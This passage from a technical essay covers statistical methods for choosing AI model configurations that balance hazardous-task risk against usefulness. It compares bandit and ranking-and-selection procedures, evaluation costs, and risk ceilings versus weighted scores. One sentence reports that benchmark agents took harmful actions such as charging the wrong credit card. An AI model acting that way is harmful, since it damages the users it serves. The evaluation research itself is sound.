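| 3 | 186 | A, 0.07 | accept A |
| 4 | 279 | B and D, 0.03 | reject D, accept B |

The gaps tie in the last round because two remaining configurations always have equal gaps when one dominates the other. The procedure breaks such ties by removing the dominated configuration first. If it removed B first, D would be the last one left and would enter the set.

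B and D end up with 279 pairs each instead of 200. If the earlier decisions are right, B appears to dominate D about 71 percent of the time, up from 64 percent with equal division. A second version removes half of the remaining configurations in each round. It would drop C and E after 66 pairs and A after 177, leaving 343 each for B and D, and B would then appear to dominate D 75 percent of the time. But this version classifies C and E on much less data.

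Kone and colleagues tested both versions on a simulation of 20 Covid-19 vaccine combinations with three measures of immune response, on 206 hardware designs with two measures, and on synthetic problems, with 4,000 repetitions of each. Both clearly beat equal division in every test, especially when there were many candidates, and neither version was consistently better than the other. They also adapted a fixed-confidence procedure that requires a number for the problem's difficulty in advance. The procedure was competitive when they supplied that number, but failed badly when the number was estimated from the data.

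For the one-at-a-time version, the proven error limit is

2(K − 1)² |P| d exp( −(T − K) / (144 σ² c H₂) ),

where |P| is the size of the Pareto set, d is the number of measures, σ² is at most ¼ for pass-or-fail runs, and H₂ is the largest value of i/gap² when the gaps are in ascending order and i is the position in that order. For the five configurations H₂ is 2,222. The limit then stays above 1, and so excludes nothing, until the budget reaches about 750,000 pairs.

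The form of this limit is more useful than its constants. Equal division has a similar limit, but with K divided by the smallest squared gap (here 5,556) in place of c × H₂ (here 3,963). Dropping configurations therefore has a modest advantage with five configurations and a larger one when a long list contains only a few hard cases. Kone and colleagues also prove that on some families of problems no procedure can improve the exponent by more than a constant times about log K, though the constant is in the hundreds.

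The exponential form still holds under adaptive allocation because the first round divides a fixed fraction of the budget equally among the configurations. With five configurations, that fraction is 56 percent. Li and Wan restored exponential decay in the single-winner problem by also reserving a fixed fraction of the budget for equal allocation.

### Why equal division competes at small budgets

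With only 100 pairs in total, the first removal would come after 11 pairs per configuration. The standard error of a usefulness score near 0.6 is then about 0.15, as large as the widest true gap on the list. The procedure also selects the largest of five observed gaps, which chance has probably inflated. If chance has pushed a true member below one of its rivals, the procedure rejects it, and later runs cannot reverse the rejection.

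Equal division would give each configuration 20 pairs and leave all decisions until the end. This wastes runs on easy cases, but later runs can still offset misleading early results. Elimination becomes worthwhile once the first round is long enough to settle the easy cases reliably.

It also requires knowing the budget in advance, because every target n_r depends on T. An evaluator who gets extra computing time halfway through can spend it on the configurations still in testing, but will have dropped the others based on less data than the full budget would have allowed.

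### Stopping at a stated confidence

Most of the bandit work fixes the error probability δ instead of the budget. Auer and colleagues sampled the undecided candidates equally and used confidence bounds to accept or reject them. *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification* replaced equal sampling with a rule that chooses each trial based on the results so far. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model*, put these guarantees and their own fixed-budget guarantee in comparable terms. The table leaves out constants.

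| Procedure | Trials needed for error probability δ |
| --- | --- |
| Auer and colleagues, equal sampling with removals | Σ 1/gap² × log(1/δ) |
| *Adaptive Algorithms*, one trial at a time | same form, slightly smaller |
| Kone and colleagues, fixed budget | Σ 1/gap² × log K × log(1/δ) |
| Crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024) | T* × log(1/δ), for very small δ |

The 2025 paper adds a version for candidates whose scores depend linearly on h known features. Only the h smallest gaps then count. This could help when comparing twenty settings of one safety filter, but not twenty unrelated models.

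The last row comes from *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Bandits*. The quantity T* is a floor for every procedure, and the argument behind it is fairly short. A procedure that errs with probability at most δ, whatever the true scores are, has to collect enough evidence to rule out every other set of scores that would give a different Pareto set. If the procedure divides its trials in shares wᵢ, the evidence per trial against an alternative ν is Σ wᵢ d(μᵢ, νᵢ), where μ is the true set of scores and d measures how easily a trial tells the two apart. The best shares make the evidence against the hardest alternative as strong as possible:

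1/T* = max over w of min over ν of Σ wᵢ d(μᵢ, νᵢ).

The expected number of trials is then at least T* × [(1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) + δ log(δ/(1 − δ))]. For the five configurations, B and D are equally useful at about 0.60 in the hardest alternative, and T* is about 1,300 pairs. With δ = 0.05 the bracket is 2.65, so no procedure with a 95 percent guarantee can average fewer than about 3,500 pairs, or 7,000 runs. Equal division would need at least 7,900 pairs by the same calculation, so adaptive sampling can save at most a little more than half of the pairs here.

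Crepon and colleagues' method, Track-and-Stop, reaches the floor as δ approaches zero. It estimates the scores, calculates the best shares of trials for those estimates, chooses the next trials to move towards those shares, and stops when the evidence against every alternative is strong enough. Each round takes computing time proportional to K|P|ᵈ, which is 45 for the five configurations but over a billion for 50 candidates with five measures and 30 members in the set.

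### What a tolerance buys

None of these procedures can handle a tie. The sixth configuration from earlier has the same true risk as B, so its gap under strict dominance is zero, and B's gap falls to zero too. Then 1/gap² is infinite, and a procedure that must return the exact answer would normally never stop.

Yoon's doctoral thesis, *New multi-objective ranking and selection procedures for discrete stochastic simulation problems* (2018), extended the indifference zone to several measures with a procedure called MMY. The user sets a minimum probability P* of a correct selection, and a *relaxed* Pareto set counts as correct. The variant MMY1 is meant to select the ordinary Pareto set, and the variant MMY2 is meant to select Pareto members with an indifference zone. The proofs use a Bayesian model of the unknown scores. In four simulation case studies, all three procedures were correct more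 often than P* required, and MMY did better than MOCBA in many comparisons.

*Adaptive Algorithms* relaxes the target in a similar way. Its procedure may stop with dominated candidates still in the set, as long as none falls short by more than a chosen ε. With an ε of 5 points, D could stay, because B leads it by only 3 points on the measure where they are closest.

Replacing every gap below the tolerance with the tolerance itself gives a rough estimate of the saving. A tolerance of 5 points reduces the total effort for the five configurations from 2,530 to about 1,110. A tolerance of 2 points saves nothing on them, but it makes the effort finite for the problem with the tie. The tolerance should probably be smaller for risk than for usefulness, because 2 points are hardly noticeable on a usefulness score of 0.62 but would increase A's risk of 0.05 by 40 percent.

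### CoPSI: configurations with unequal costs

Xue and colleagues adapted empirical gap elimination to language models whose runs differ in price. Their procedure, CoPSI (cost-aware Pareto set identification), removes one configuration per phase by the same gap rule. Only the target changes:

n_r = B / (L × C_r), rounded down,

where B is the budget in units of cost, C_r is the cost of running every remaining configuration once, and L is a constant that keeps the total within the budget. An expensive configuration gets as many runs as a cheap one for as long as both are in testing. Its price matters because C_r falls sharply when it leaves. If a run of E cost four times as much as a run of any other configuration, E's removal would double the target for the rest. (CoPSI gives each configuration a single price, so it can't choose between a cheap risk test and an expensive usefulness test.)

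The error limit quoted earlier depends on a difficulty H, which is the largest value, over all groups of configurations, of a group's total cost divided by a squared gap. For a group of k configurations, that gap is the k-th smallest on the list. With equal costs, H is the same as H₂, and for the five configurations the limit is uninformative below about 6 million pairs. CoPSI can also leave money unspent, because L allows for the worst case. With five equal costs and a budget of 1,000, it stops after spending 777, and an evaluator would do well to spend the rest on the last two configurations.

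Xue and colleagues tested 108 configurations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 132 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Each configuration combined a model, a temperature (how randomly the model picks words), a length limit and a prompt style. They measured each configuration's accuracy and speed on 1,000 questions. The models, which included GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, were small and old by 2026 standards, and no configuration got more than 17 percent of the GSM8K problems right.

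The configurations in the full lists scored too close together for a test of exact identification. Accuracy on PIQA ran from 46.2 to 57.1 percent, and with 1,000 questions only about 110 different scores are possible in that range, so some of the 132 configurations had to tie. Xue and colleagues therefore tested exact identification on 14 configurations, seven models at two temperatures each, chosen without looking at the results. Even among these, the smallest gaps were 0.005 on GSM8K and 0.010 on PIQA. By the inverse-square rule, a gap of 0.005 takes 36 times as much effort as the gap between B and D.

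They compared CoPSI with equal division and with the cost-blind procedure of Kone and colleagues, over 500 repetitions. At the largest budget, an average of 5,000 runs per configuration, the estimated Pareto set was wrong this often:

| Procedure | GSM8K | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoPSI | 0.004 | 0.148 |
| Elimination, ignoring cost | 0.006 | 0.164 |
| Equal division | 0.026 | 0.270 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from elimination. On GSM8K, the first two rows differ by one wrong set, two against three. Token use varied too little to matter much, from 118 to 147 tokens per run on GSM8K and from 95 to 152 on PIQA. Equal division was competitive at the smallest budgets, which Xue and colleagues also attribute to early decisions on noisy data.

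The experiments on the full lists used the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrongly included members and equals 1 for a perfect set. With 200 runs per configuration, CoPSI scored 0.727 on GSM8K and equal division scored 0.677. On PIQA the scores were 0.486 and 0.409. CoPSI was ahead even at 10 runs per configuration, by 0.323 to 0.265 on GSM8K, so equal division isn't always better at small budgets. With over a hundred candidates, many are bad enough to reject almost at once, and F1 penalizes a few wrong decisions less than an exact-match measure does.

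### VB-EGE: human votes instead of scores

Shan and colleagues worked with votes from sites such as Chatbot Arena, where each vote compares two anonymous answers rather than scoring one model alone. Their procedure, VB-EGE (vector-Borda empirical-gap elimination), compares each model with randomly chosen opponents, so each vote can be treated as an ordinary pass-or-fail run. A model's *Borda score* on a measure is its average chance of beating another model on the list. If voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a win depends on the difference between two hidden quality scores, Borda scores put the models in the same order as the hidden scores on every measure, so the Pareto set is also the same.

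VB-EGE uses a fixed confidence level and works in phases. Each new phase roughly quadruples the number of votes each remaining model has on each measure. In phase t, VB-EGE repeatedly removes the model with the largest gap until no gap exceeds 2/2ᵗ. Removed models still serve as opponents, because a Borda score would otherwise change meaning as the list shrank.

VB-EGE returns the exact strict Pareto set with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of votes proportional to d × Σ 1/gap², apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how widely the models differ. Shan and colleagues also prove that when every gap is at least Δ, any procedure with this guarantee needs at least d(K − 1)/Δ² votes, times a factor that grows like log(1/δ), on the hardest problems. VB-EGE matches this lower bound in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

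The published constants are very conservative. The proof covers pass-or-fail scores, so they can be applied to the five configurations. With δ = 0.05, the procedure would drop E after about 4,800 runs on each measure. B and D would need at least 84,000 each, and more often 347,000, although about 1,070 are enough for the data to show B dominating D with 95 percent probability.

Shan and colleagues compared VB-EGE with three methods that never remove a model. Focal Borda is VB-EGE without elimination. BT-MLE samples all pairs of models equally and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Borda plug-in samples in the same way and averages the observed win rates. The table gives the mean number of votes, in millions, before each method stopped. All four methods found the right set in all 100 trials on every dataset.

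| Dataset | VB-EGE | Focal Borda | BT-MLE | Borda plug-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, 35 models, 5 kinds of task | 86.8 | 1,435.7 | 1,586.3 | 26,164 |
| SearchArena, 8 models, 9 kinds of request | 124.3 | 492.7 | 149.1 | 1,890 |
| VisionArena, 12 models, 8 kinds of image task | 8.8 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 251.6 |

Focal Borda is the most informative baseline because it differs from VB-EGE only in keeping every model to the end. Compared with Focal Borda, elimination reduced the number of votes needed by a factor of 4 to 17. The reduction compared with BT-MLE on SearchArena was only a factor of 1.2, which suggests that a better estimator can make up for much of the inefficiency of equal sampling. In synthetic tests where all the dominated models were equally hard to classify, elimination saved almost no votes, and with 16 models BT-MLE needed only half as many votes as VB-EGE.

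An exploratory version of Track-and-Stop needed more votes than VB-EGE in 27 of 28 synthetic settings. This version used shortcuts to keep the computation manageable, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the full method, but it does show that optimality at very small δ may mean little at δ = 0.05.

### Why replayed data flatters a method

The Arena experiment simulated 86.8 million votes by drawing with replacement from 73,135 usable logged records, an average of about 1,190 draws per record. For SearchArena, the simulation drew 124.3 million times from 4,305 records. CoPSI's test also drew with replacement, on a smaller scale, taking an average of 5,000 results per configuration from 800 logged answers.

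Replay makes a problem easier partly because it treats the averages in the log as the truth and ignores the log's sampling error. In the GSM8K subset, the smallest gap is 0.005, or four questions out of 800. At an accuracy of 10 percent, the standard error of a difference between two configurations on 800 questions is about 0.015, so a new set of questions could easily produce a different Pareto set. A method that recovers the logged set 99.6 percent of the time may therefore find the true set much less often.

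Replay also supplies unlimited independent draws. A real evaluator who has used all 800 questions must write more, because asking the old ones again can reduce only the error that comes from the model answering inconsistently. Within the replay, reading each of the 800 logged results once gives the logged averages exactly, using less than a sixth of the largest budget.

The comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the error rates because every method draws from the same log. However, CoPSI's lead over equal division is widest at budgets so large that an evaluator with 800 questions would have to repeat some.

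What to log can matter more than which method to use. Shan and colleagues had dropped all ties and all votes that both answers were bad. When they counted each of these as half a win, a fourth model entered the Arena Pareto set. The VisionArena set stayed the same, but its smallest gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.006, and VB-EGE needed 13 times as many votes.

### A few representatives instead of the whole set

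Much of this effort goes into deciding whether another nearly equivalent configuration belongs on the list, which someone who can deploy only two or three may not need to know. Auer and colleagues considered looking for a sparse cover of the Pareto set, and several procedures are now designed to find a shorter list from the start.

The simplest approach stops once it has accepted k members. Kone and colleagues give a variant of empirical gap elimination that does this. With k = 2 and the earlier budget of 1,000 pairs, it would return C and A after 810 pairs and leave B and D unresolved. C and A are the easiest members to confirm, but that doesn't mean they are the most useful pair.

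In *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Chen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) instead look for the best candidate on each measure. Their algorithm reaches the corresponding lower limit as δ becomes small. In the example, this also gives A and C, and again B doesn't need to be compared with D. But if one of the measures is a risk score, the best candidate on that measure could be a system that refuses everything.

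In *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix the number of representatives, L, and judge a set by its worst shortfall:

Φ(S) = max over measures of weight × (best score on the list − best score within S).

With L = 1 and equal weights, B is the best choice in the example. Its worst shortfall is 13 points, on usefulness, compared with 17 for D, 20 for C, 25 for A and 35 for E. With L = 2, A and C together have no shortfall. The target is more useful with many measures, because the Pareto set may then contain most of the list.

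Their algorithm starts with every possible set of L candidates. After each phase, it computes an optimistic and a pessimistic shortfall for each set and drops any set whose optimistic shortfall is worse than another set's pessimistic one. Each run of a candidate provides data on every set that contains it. Choosing five candidates from 50 already gives about 2.1 million possible sets, so Xue, Liu and colleagues also offer a fast approximation that may return more candidates than requested.

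They tested the exact algorithm on 12 versions of an income classifier, using accuracy on each of 15 demographic groups as the measures and L = 2. It found the right pair in all 100 trials. It used about half as many samples as equal sampling, and a third as many as a method that first finds the best classifier for every group.

This way of scoring a set assumes that the set does as well on each measure as its best member does. That is reasonable for usefulness, because a developer can send coding requests to one configuration and translation to another. It is wrong for risk. If A and C are both available, the formula gives the pair A's risk of 0.05, but someone intending harm will use C. A set of configurations that people can choose between is about as risky as its riskiest member, so a shortlist for deployment would have to count the worst risk score in the set.

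## Splitting runs between risk tests and usefulness tests

The procedures so far mostly measure both risk and usefulness in every trial of a configuration. Hazardous items and legitimate items usually belong to separate tests, though, so an evaluator need not run both equally often. The evaluator can instead divide runs among combinations of a configuration and a measure, such as "D on usefulness". Five configurations and two measures give ten such combinations, and the price of a run can differ widely among them.

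### What a run costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent models on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run and a maximum below $60. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the study, limited runs to 1,000 turns. Its average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

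Evaluators can make risk runs cheaper by lowering the token limit, but this also changes the risk score, usually downwards. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how long a cyber task models can complete. It does this to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do.

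Usefulness runs can cost less or more than AISI's average hacking attempt. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 agent runs on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in the proof language Lean, cost $125,606 for 3,069 runs, or $41 each, which is four times the AISI average.

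The cost of running the same test also varies between configurations. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, cost $43 to run on the cheapest of ten models and $3,272 on the most expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

The cost of a run can also depend on its result. In *AutoformBench*, failed runs cost $57 on average and successful ones $28, presumably because hard problems keep a model working for longer. On a hazardous test, failed runs could cost more or less than successful ones. A configuration that tries and fails may use its whole token allowance, while one that refuses at once costs almost nothing.

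### MOCBA-B

Zhao and colleagues designed MOCBA-B for pass-or-fail scores where each measure has its own test. Its inputs are three budgets, one for each stage.

1. Divide the first budget equally among all combinations of configuration and measure.
2. Estimate the Pareto set and the exponents of all the possible errors from the observed rates, using the pass-or-fail formula given earlier. Find the error with the smallest exponent and the two configurations involved. Give both of them one run on every measure. Repeat until the second budget is gone.
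3. Find the smallest exponent in the same way. If the error is a wrongful exclusion, again give both configurations one run on every measure. If it is a wrongful inclusion, give both one run on only the measure where the ordering is least certain. Repeat until the third budget is gone.

The second stage doesn't yet choose between measures because early noise could point to the wrong one.

Suppose the five configurations have had 200 runs each on both measures, and the observed rates equal the true ones. The smallest exponent is the one for wrongly including D because of its usefulness score. Stage two would add four runs, one on each measure for B and D. Stage three would add two, both on usefulness. If the observed rates stayed the same, stage three would keep adding usefulness runs until B and D had about 232 each. The risk ordering would then be less certain than the usefulness ordering,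 and the procedure would switch between the two measures.

Stage three still wastes some runs when the most likely error is wrongly excluding a configuration such as A. B really is more useful than A, so only risk runs can show that B doesn't dominate A, but MOCBA-B would add a usefulness run for each risk run.

Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on four synthetic problems, each with ten designs, five measures and five Pareto members. They drew the true rates at random from 0 to 1, 0 to 0.5, 0.25 to 0.75 or 0.5 to 1. The total budget was 15,000 runs: 1,000 for the first stage (20 per combination), 10,000 for the second and 4,000 for the third. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

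MOCBA-B found the correct set much more often than equal allocation in all four problems. It came close to a version that used the theoretically best shares, calculated from the true rates, and beat that version throughout on the problem with rates from 0 to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MOCBA-B was better at keeping dominated designs out on that problem, where the Pareto members were easy to identify.

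The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from choosing between measures. At most 4,000 of the 15,000 runs could differ by measure, and no competing procedure directed runs to the right designs while always testing every measure. Every run also used the same amount of the budget, so MOCBA-B has no rule for runs that use different amounts.

### Choosing a configuration and a measure together

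A variant of M-MOBA samples one measure at a time, again choosing each sample by its chance of changing the estimated Pareto set. On the synthetic problem with 16 designs, it identified the correct set more often than ordinary M-MOBA at every budget tested.

In the example with 200 runs per measure, another 100 runs on D's usefulness would have about a 2.4 percent chance of changing the set. The chance is 2.2 percent for B's usefulness, 2.0 percent for D's risk and 1.2 percent for B's risk. If all runs cost the same, testing D's usefulness therefore has a slight priority.

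Dividing each probability by the price of the batch makes the rule sensitive to cost. If a usefulness run costs $1 and a risk run $20, the rule buys 200 more usefulness runs for each of B and D, for $400 in all, before it pays $2,000 for 100 risk runs on D. (This again assumes that the observed rates don't move.)

Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke (2023), in *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations*, also divide value by cost, but they measure value by what a decision maker would gain. For a given set of weights on the measures, the value of one more observation is

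(expected best weighted score after the observation − best weighted score now) / cost of that measure.

They average this over many possible weights and choose the design and measure with the highest result. On two families of 100 synthetic problems, with prices of 1 and 10 for testing the two measures, their method did better than a version that always tested both. The problems favored their method because the cheaper measure was also harder to learn, so the method could skip many expensive observations. B and D offer less scope for this because their risk and usefulness orderings are about equally hard to determine.

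A rule that favours fast measures can leave the slow one poorly estimated. *Alleviating Search Bias in Bayesian Evolutionary Optimization with Many Heterogeneous Objectives* (2022) treats this imbalance as a source of search bias, and fits one model to the candidates tested on every measure and another to those tested only on the fast ones. For AI configurations, requiring a minimum number of risk runs for every candidate would be a simpler safeguard.

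Another way to save runs is to predict one measure from another. In *Learning What to Evaluate*, Renganathan and Bachman (2026) fit a joint model to all measures and calculate how strongly the model's predictions depend on each other for each candidate. Their method tests every measure when this dependence is weak, but only the subset most informative about the rest when it is strong. On one problem with two objectives and six constraints, it needed 692 evaluations instead of 1,280. Their proof of convergence requires that no measure go permanently untested.

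Safeguards weaken the case for applying this to risk and usefulness. More capable models tend to do better on both kinds of task, but safeguards are meant to break that link. A joint model trained mostly on unprotected configurations would overestimate the risk of a well-protected one, and a model trained on protected configurations could miss a safeguard that fails. Risk also takes more resources to measure than usefulness, and bad predictions of it do more harm.

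### An illustration: the bill for separating B from D

The following calculation uses the invented configurations B and D and is not a published result. Both get x_r runs on risk, at a price of c_r each, and x_u runs on usefulness, at a price of c_u each. The bill is

2(c_r x_r + c_u x_u).

The pair exponents derived earlier were 0.00193 per run for risk and 0.00167 for usefulness. One flip is enough to put D in the set, so the smaller exponent counts:

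min(0.00193 x_r, 0.00167 x_u).

Raising the larger term doesn't help, so the best plan makes the terms equal. This gives x_r / x_u = 0.00167/0.00193, or about 0.86, which puts 46 percent of the runs on risk and 54 percent on usefulness. Prices limit how many runs the evaluator can afford, but they don't change the split. If a risk run costs 20 times as much as a usefulness run, risk tests still make up 46 percent of the runs but take about 95 percent of the money.

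For D to exclude B, both orderings must flip, so the exponents add:

0.00193 x_r + 0.00167 x_u.

A dollar spent on risk tests now adds information proportional to 0.00193/c_r, and a dollar spent on usefulness tests adds information proportional to 0.00167/c_u, where c_r and c_u are the costs per run. All the money should go to the tests with the larger value. These are the risk tests only if a risk run costs less than about 1.16 times as much as a usefulness run. If a risk run costs 20 times as much, usefulness tests provide about 17 times as much information per dollar.

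The table shows the total cost, calculated with the normal approximation, when each usefulness run costs $1, each risk run costs $20 and the chance of the error in question is 5 percent.

| Plan | Risk runs each | Usefulness runs each | Bill for B and D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep D out, equal numbers of runs | 1,070 | 1,070 | $44,900 |
| Keep D out, 46/54 split | 990 | 1,145 | $41,900 |
| Keep D out, cheapest split | 730 | 2,170 | $33,500 |
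| Keep B in, risk only | 701 | 0 | $28,000 |
| Keep B in, usefulness only | 0 | 811 | $1,600 |

The claim that prices don't affect the split rests on the 46/54 result, which concerns the decay rate and so describes very large budgets. The third row shows that prices can affect the split at a 5 percent error target. There, the evaluator can save a fifth of the money by accepting a higher chance of a flip on risk and almost eliminating the chance of a flip on usefulness.

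The size of this adjustment follows from the exponents. If the probability of each flip is roughly exp(−exponent), the cheapest plan keeps the usefulness exponent ahead of the risk exponent by

log( 20 × 0.00167/0.00193 ) ≈ 2.9.

That lead stays the same as the target gets stricter, but the exponents grow, so the best split slowly approaches 46/54. With a target of 0.1 percent, the most efficient plan saves only 8 percent compared with equal flip probabilities. Most AI evaluations are too small for the 46/54 split to be the most efficient.

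The last two rows also need a caveat, because an evaluator who made no risk runs would have no risk scores and couldn't construct a Pareto set. For B and D, the plan with fewer runs isn't enough anyway, because the evaluator still has to exclude D from the set.

The cheap plan is more relevant to a dominated configuration that some other rival rules out. C rules out E, so we only need to compare B with E to make sure that E doesn't rule out B. B is 28 points safer than E but only 2 points more useful. One risk run on each therefore adds more than 250 times as much to the exponent as one usefulness run on each, so risk tests are better value even at 20 times the price.

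The 46/54 plan for B and D would cost about $24,000 at AISI's average of $10 for a risk run and $1.84 for a usefulness run. If each usefulness run cost $41, as in AutoformBench, the total would be about $114,000, with four-fifths spent on usefulness runs.

All these plans give B and D the same number of runs on a measure. If one configuration costs more to run, it should get fewer runs. The usual formula sets each configuration's number of runs in proportion to the standard deviation of a single run divided by the square root of the price per run. If a risk run on D cost four times as much as one on B, B should get about 1.8 times as many. This would reduce the cost of the comparison by only about 7 percent, so equal numbers are a reasonable default unless the prices are very different.

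### When one transcript gives both scores

Sometimes a single agent run provides evidence on both risk and usefulness. Kapoor and colleagues scored their runs for accuracy, then used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the nine benchmarks. They found agents taking actions that would be disastrous in a real product, such as charging the wrong credit card for a flight.

When each run gives both a risk score and a usefulness score, the evaluator cannot split runs between the two and decides only which configurations to run. Feldman and Hunter designed SCORE for this setting.

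If B and D had the same true rates on such a test, the evaluator would need between about 810 and 1,080 transcripts for each to keep D out with 95 percent probability. The low figure applies if the two orderings tend to flip together, and the high one if they never do. Separate tests would take about 2,130 runs per configuration under the 46/54 plan, so sharing transcripts cuts the number of runs by about half or more, though scoring each transcript twice still costs money. If human reviewers look for the harmful actions, the evaluator can save money by having them read only some of the transcripts, but then has to decide again, to some extent, how to divide effort between the two measures.

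The two kinds of risk score measure different things, however. An evaluator can see from a flight-booking log whether an agent does harm during ordinary work, but can learn little about whether it would build a working exploit for someone who asked. Shared transcripts therefore can't replace separate tests when the risk score is a success rate on hazardous tasks, as it is for A to E.

### Batches and set-up costs

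In its later stages, MOCBA-B adds a few runs at a time and recomputes everything after each addition. This works for simulations that finish in milliseconds, but Kapoor and colleagues report that running a single agent benchmark one task after another could take weeks. They reduced this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel. Anyone using MOCBA-B on agents would therefore have to add runs in larger batches.

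Batches make the allocation less precise, but the loss can be small. In the earlier example, B and D each needed 32 more usefulness runs in stage three before the allocation switched to risk. A batch of 100 runs for each would overshoot by 68, and the next batch could go to risk to restore the balance. The overshoot matters more when the batch is a large part of the remaining budget or when the runs are expensive. Renganathan and Bachman normally chose four candidates at a time and found that their method also worked at other batch sizes.

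Building the tests can take far more work than running them. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a benchmark made from known critical software flaws, each of which took 5 to 24 person-hours to reproduce and package in an isolated environment. At that rate, 990 different hazardous items would take roughly 5,000 to 24,000 hours. Legitimate tasks also take time to set up. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a common system for running agents, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week.

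An evaluator pays to build an item once and can then use it on every configuration, any number of times. This makes repeated attempts at the same item attractive, even though they reduce only the error that comes from a configuration's inconsistency. Let F be the cost of building an item, c the price of a run and K the number of configurations. Let s² be the variance between repeated attempts at the same item and t² the variance in true success rates between items. If every configuration attempts every item k times, the most precise scores for a given amount of money come from

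k = √( (s²/t²) × F/(Kc) ).

With Miller's proportions, s² is twice t². Assuming the builder's time costs $100 an hour, an item costs $500 to $2,400 to build. For five configurations at $10 per run, the formula gives four to ten attempts per item. If an item cost only $25 to build, the formula would give one attempt.

Set-up costs also limit what adaptive allocation can save. The evaluator has to build most of the hazardous items before seeing any results, so giving E fewer runs doesn't reduce that cost. Once the items exist, the only cost that should count in choosing between a risk test and a usefulness test is that of the next run. A risk test that took months to build may cost less per run than the usefulness test.

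## Treating risk as a limit instead of an objective

With a Pareto set, people can trade risk and usefulness against each other. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities may prefer a *risk ceiling*, a maximum risk score above which a configuration is rejected however useful it is. The evaluator then looks for the most useful configuration that remains. An evaluator can also combine the two scores into one weighted number and choose the configuration with the highest value. These targets require different evaluation runs because the comparisons that are hard to decide differ for each target.

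### The case for each target

The argument for reporting the whole Pareto set is short:

1. People disagree about how much extra risk a gain in usefulness is worth, and the evaluator has no authority to settle this for them.
2. Anyone who prefers less risk and more usefulness can find their favourite configuration in the Pareto set, whatever exchange rate they use.

Membership in the Pareto set puts no limit on danger. A configuration that succeeded at 95 percent of hazardous tasks and 76 percent of legitimate ones would belong to the set, because it is one point more useful than C. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, raise the same problem for clinical trials, where a drug can stay in the set despite doing very badly on one measure. The first premise is also doubtful for AI, since the people choosing a configuration are often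 not the people its misuse would hurt. A regulator could still apply a risk ceiling to the finished set, because the set always contains the most useful configuration under any ceiling, ties aside. But the evaluator will already have used runs on configurations that were too risky to be allowed.

The argument for a ceiling needs more:

1. Some risks are unacceptable for any gain in usefulness, for instance because the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it.
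2. Some value of the risk score marks where those risks begin.
3. Below that value, any difference in usefulness matters more than the remaining differences in risk.

Most disputes will be about where to set the ceiling. B is the most useful permitted configuration for any ceiling from 0.12 to just under 0.25. A ceiling of 0.11 changes the choice to A, and a ceiling of 0.25 changes it to C. Testing can't show which ceiling is right. The third premise is also hard to accept. B has more than twice A's risk, but with a ceiling of 0.13 that difference doesn't affect the choice. Taken literally, the rule ranks a configuration with risk 0.129 and usefulness 0.621 above one with no risk and usefulness 0.62.

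A weighted score, such as usefulness − λ × risk, rests on these premises:

1. Anyone who picks one configuration over another accepts some exchange rate between risk and usefulness, stated or not.
2. Stating the rate lets other people criticise it and makes decisions consistent.
3. The same rate holds over the whole range of scores.

Someone has to fix λ before seeing the scores, or they can pick whichever λ gives the answer they wanted. But at that point hardly anyone knows which configuration a given λ will favor. Here B wins only if λ is between 1 and about 1.71. A committee that chose 0.95 instead of 1.05 would get C, which has more than twice B's risk, and could not have known beforehand that the difference would change the result. Kone and colleagues point out a similar problem in early vaccine research, where nobody yet knows which immune markers deserve the most weight.

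A constant rate can also prevent a good compromise from being selected. If B's usefulness were 0.58 instead of 0.62, B would still be in the Pareto set, but at every λ either A or C would beat it. A ceiling on risk avoids this problem because each member of the Pareto set is the best choice when the ceiling equals that member's risk.

The table shows the closest comparison for each target and the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of getting that one comparison right, using the normal approximation. The weighted score uses λ = 1.2, as in the earlier example.

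| Target | Answer | Closest call | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto set | A, B and C | B against D | 1,070 per measure on each, 4,280 in all |
| Most useful under 0.13 | B | B against the ceiling | 2,860 risk runs on B |
| Highest weighted score | B | B against C | 3,380 per measure on each, about 13,500 in all |

The weighted score is the most expensive because B leads C by only 0.026, and the noise from both measures enters the comparison.

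### Constrained selection

Simulation researchers call a limit on a noisy measure a *stochastic constraint*, and a candidate that satisfies it *feasible*. In *Optimal Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets*, Hunter and Pasupathy work out how to divide trials among candidates when the goal is to find the feasible one that does best on one main measure. Their procedure discards candidates that look infeasible and picks the one that looks best among the rest. The selection is wrong if it is anything other than the true best feasible candidate, which is B when the risk ceiling is 0.13.

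Two quantities are enough to describe the possible mistakes. Let aᵢ be configuration i's share of the trials, tᵢ its distance from the ceiling and vᵢ the variance of one risk run. With normally distributed scores, the probability that i appears on the wrong side of the ceiling has the decay rate

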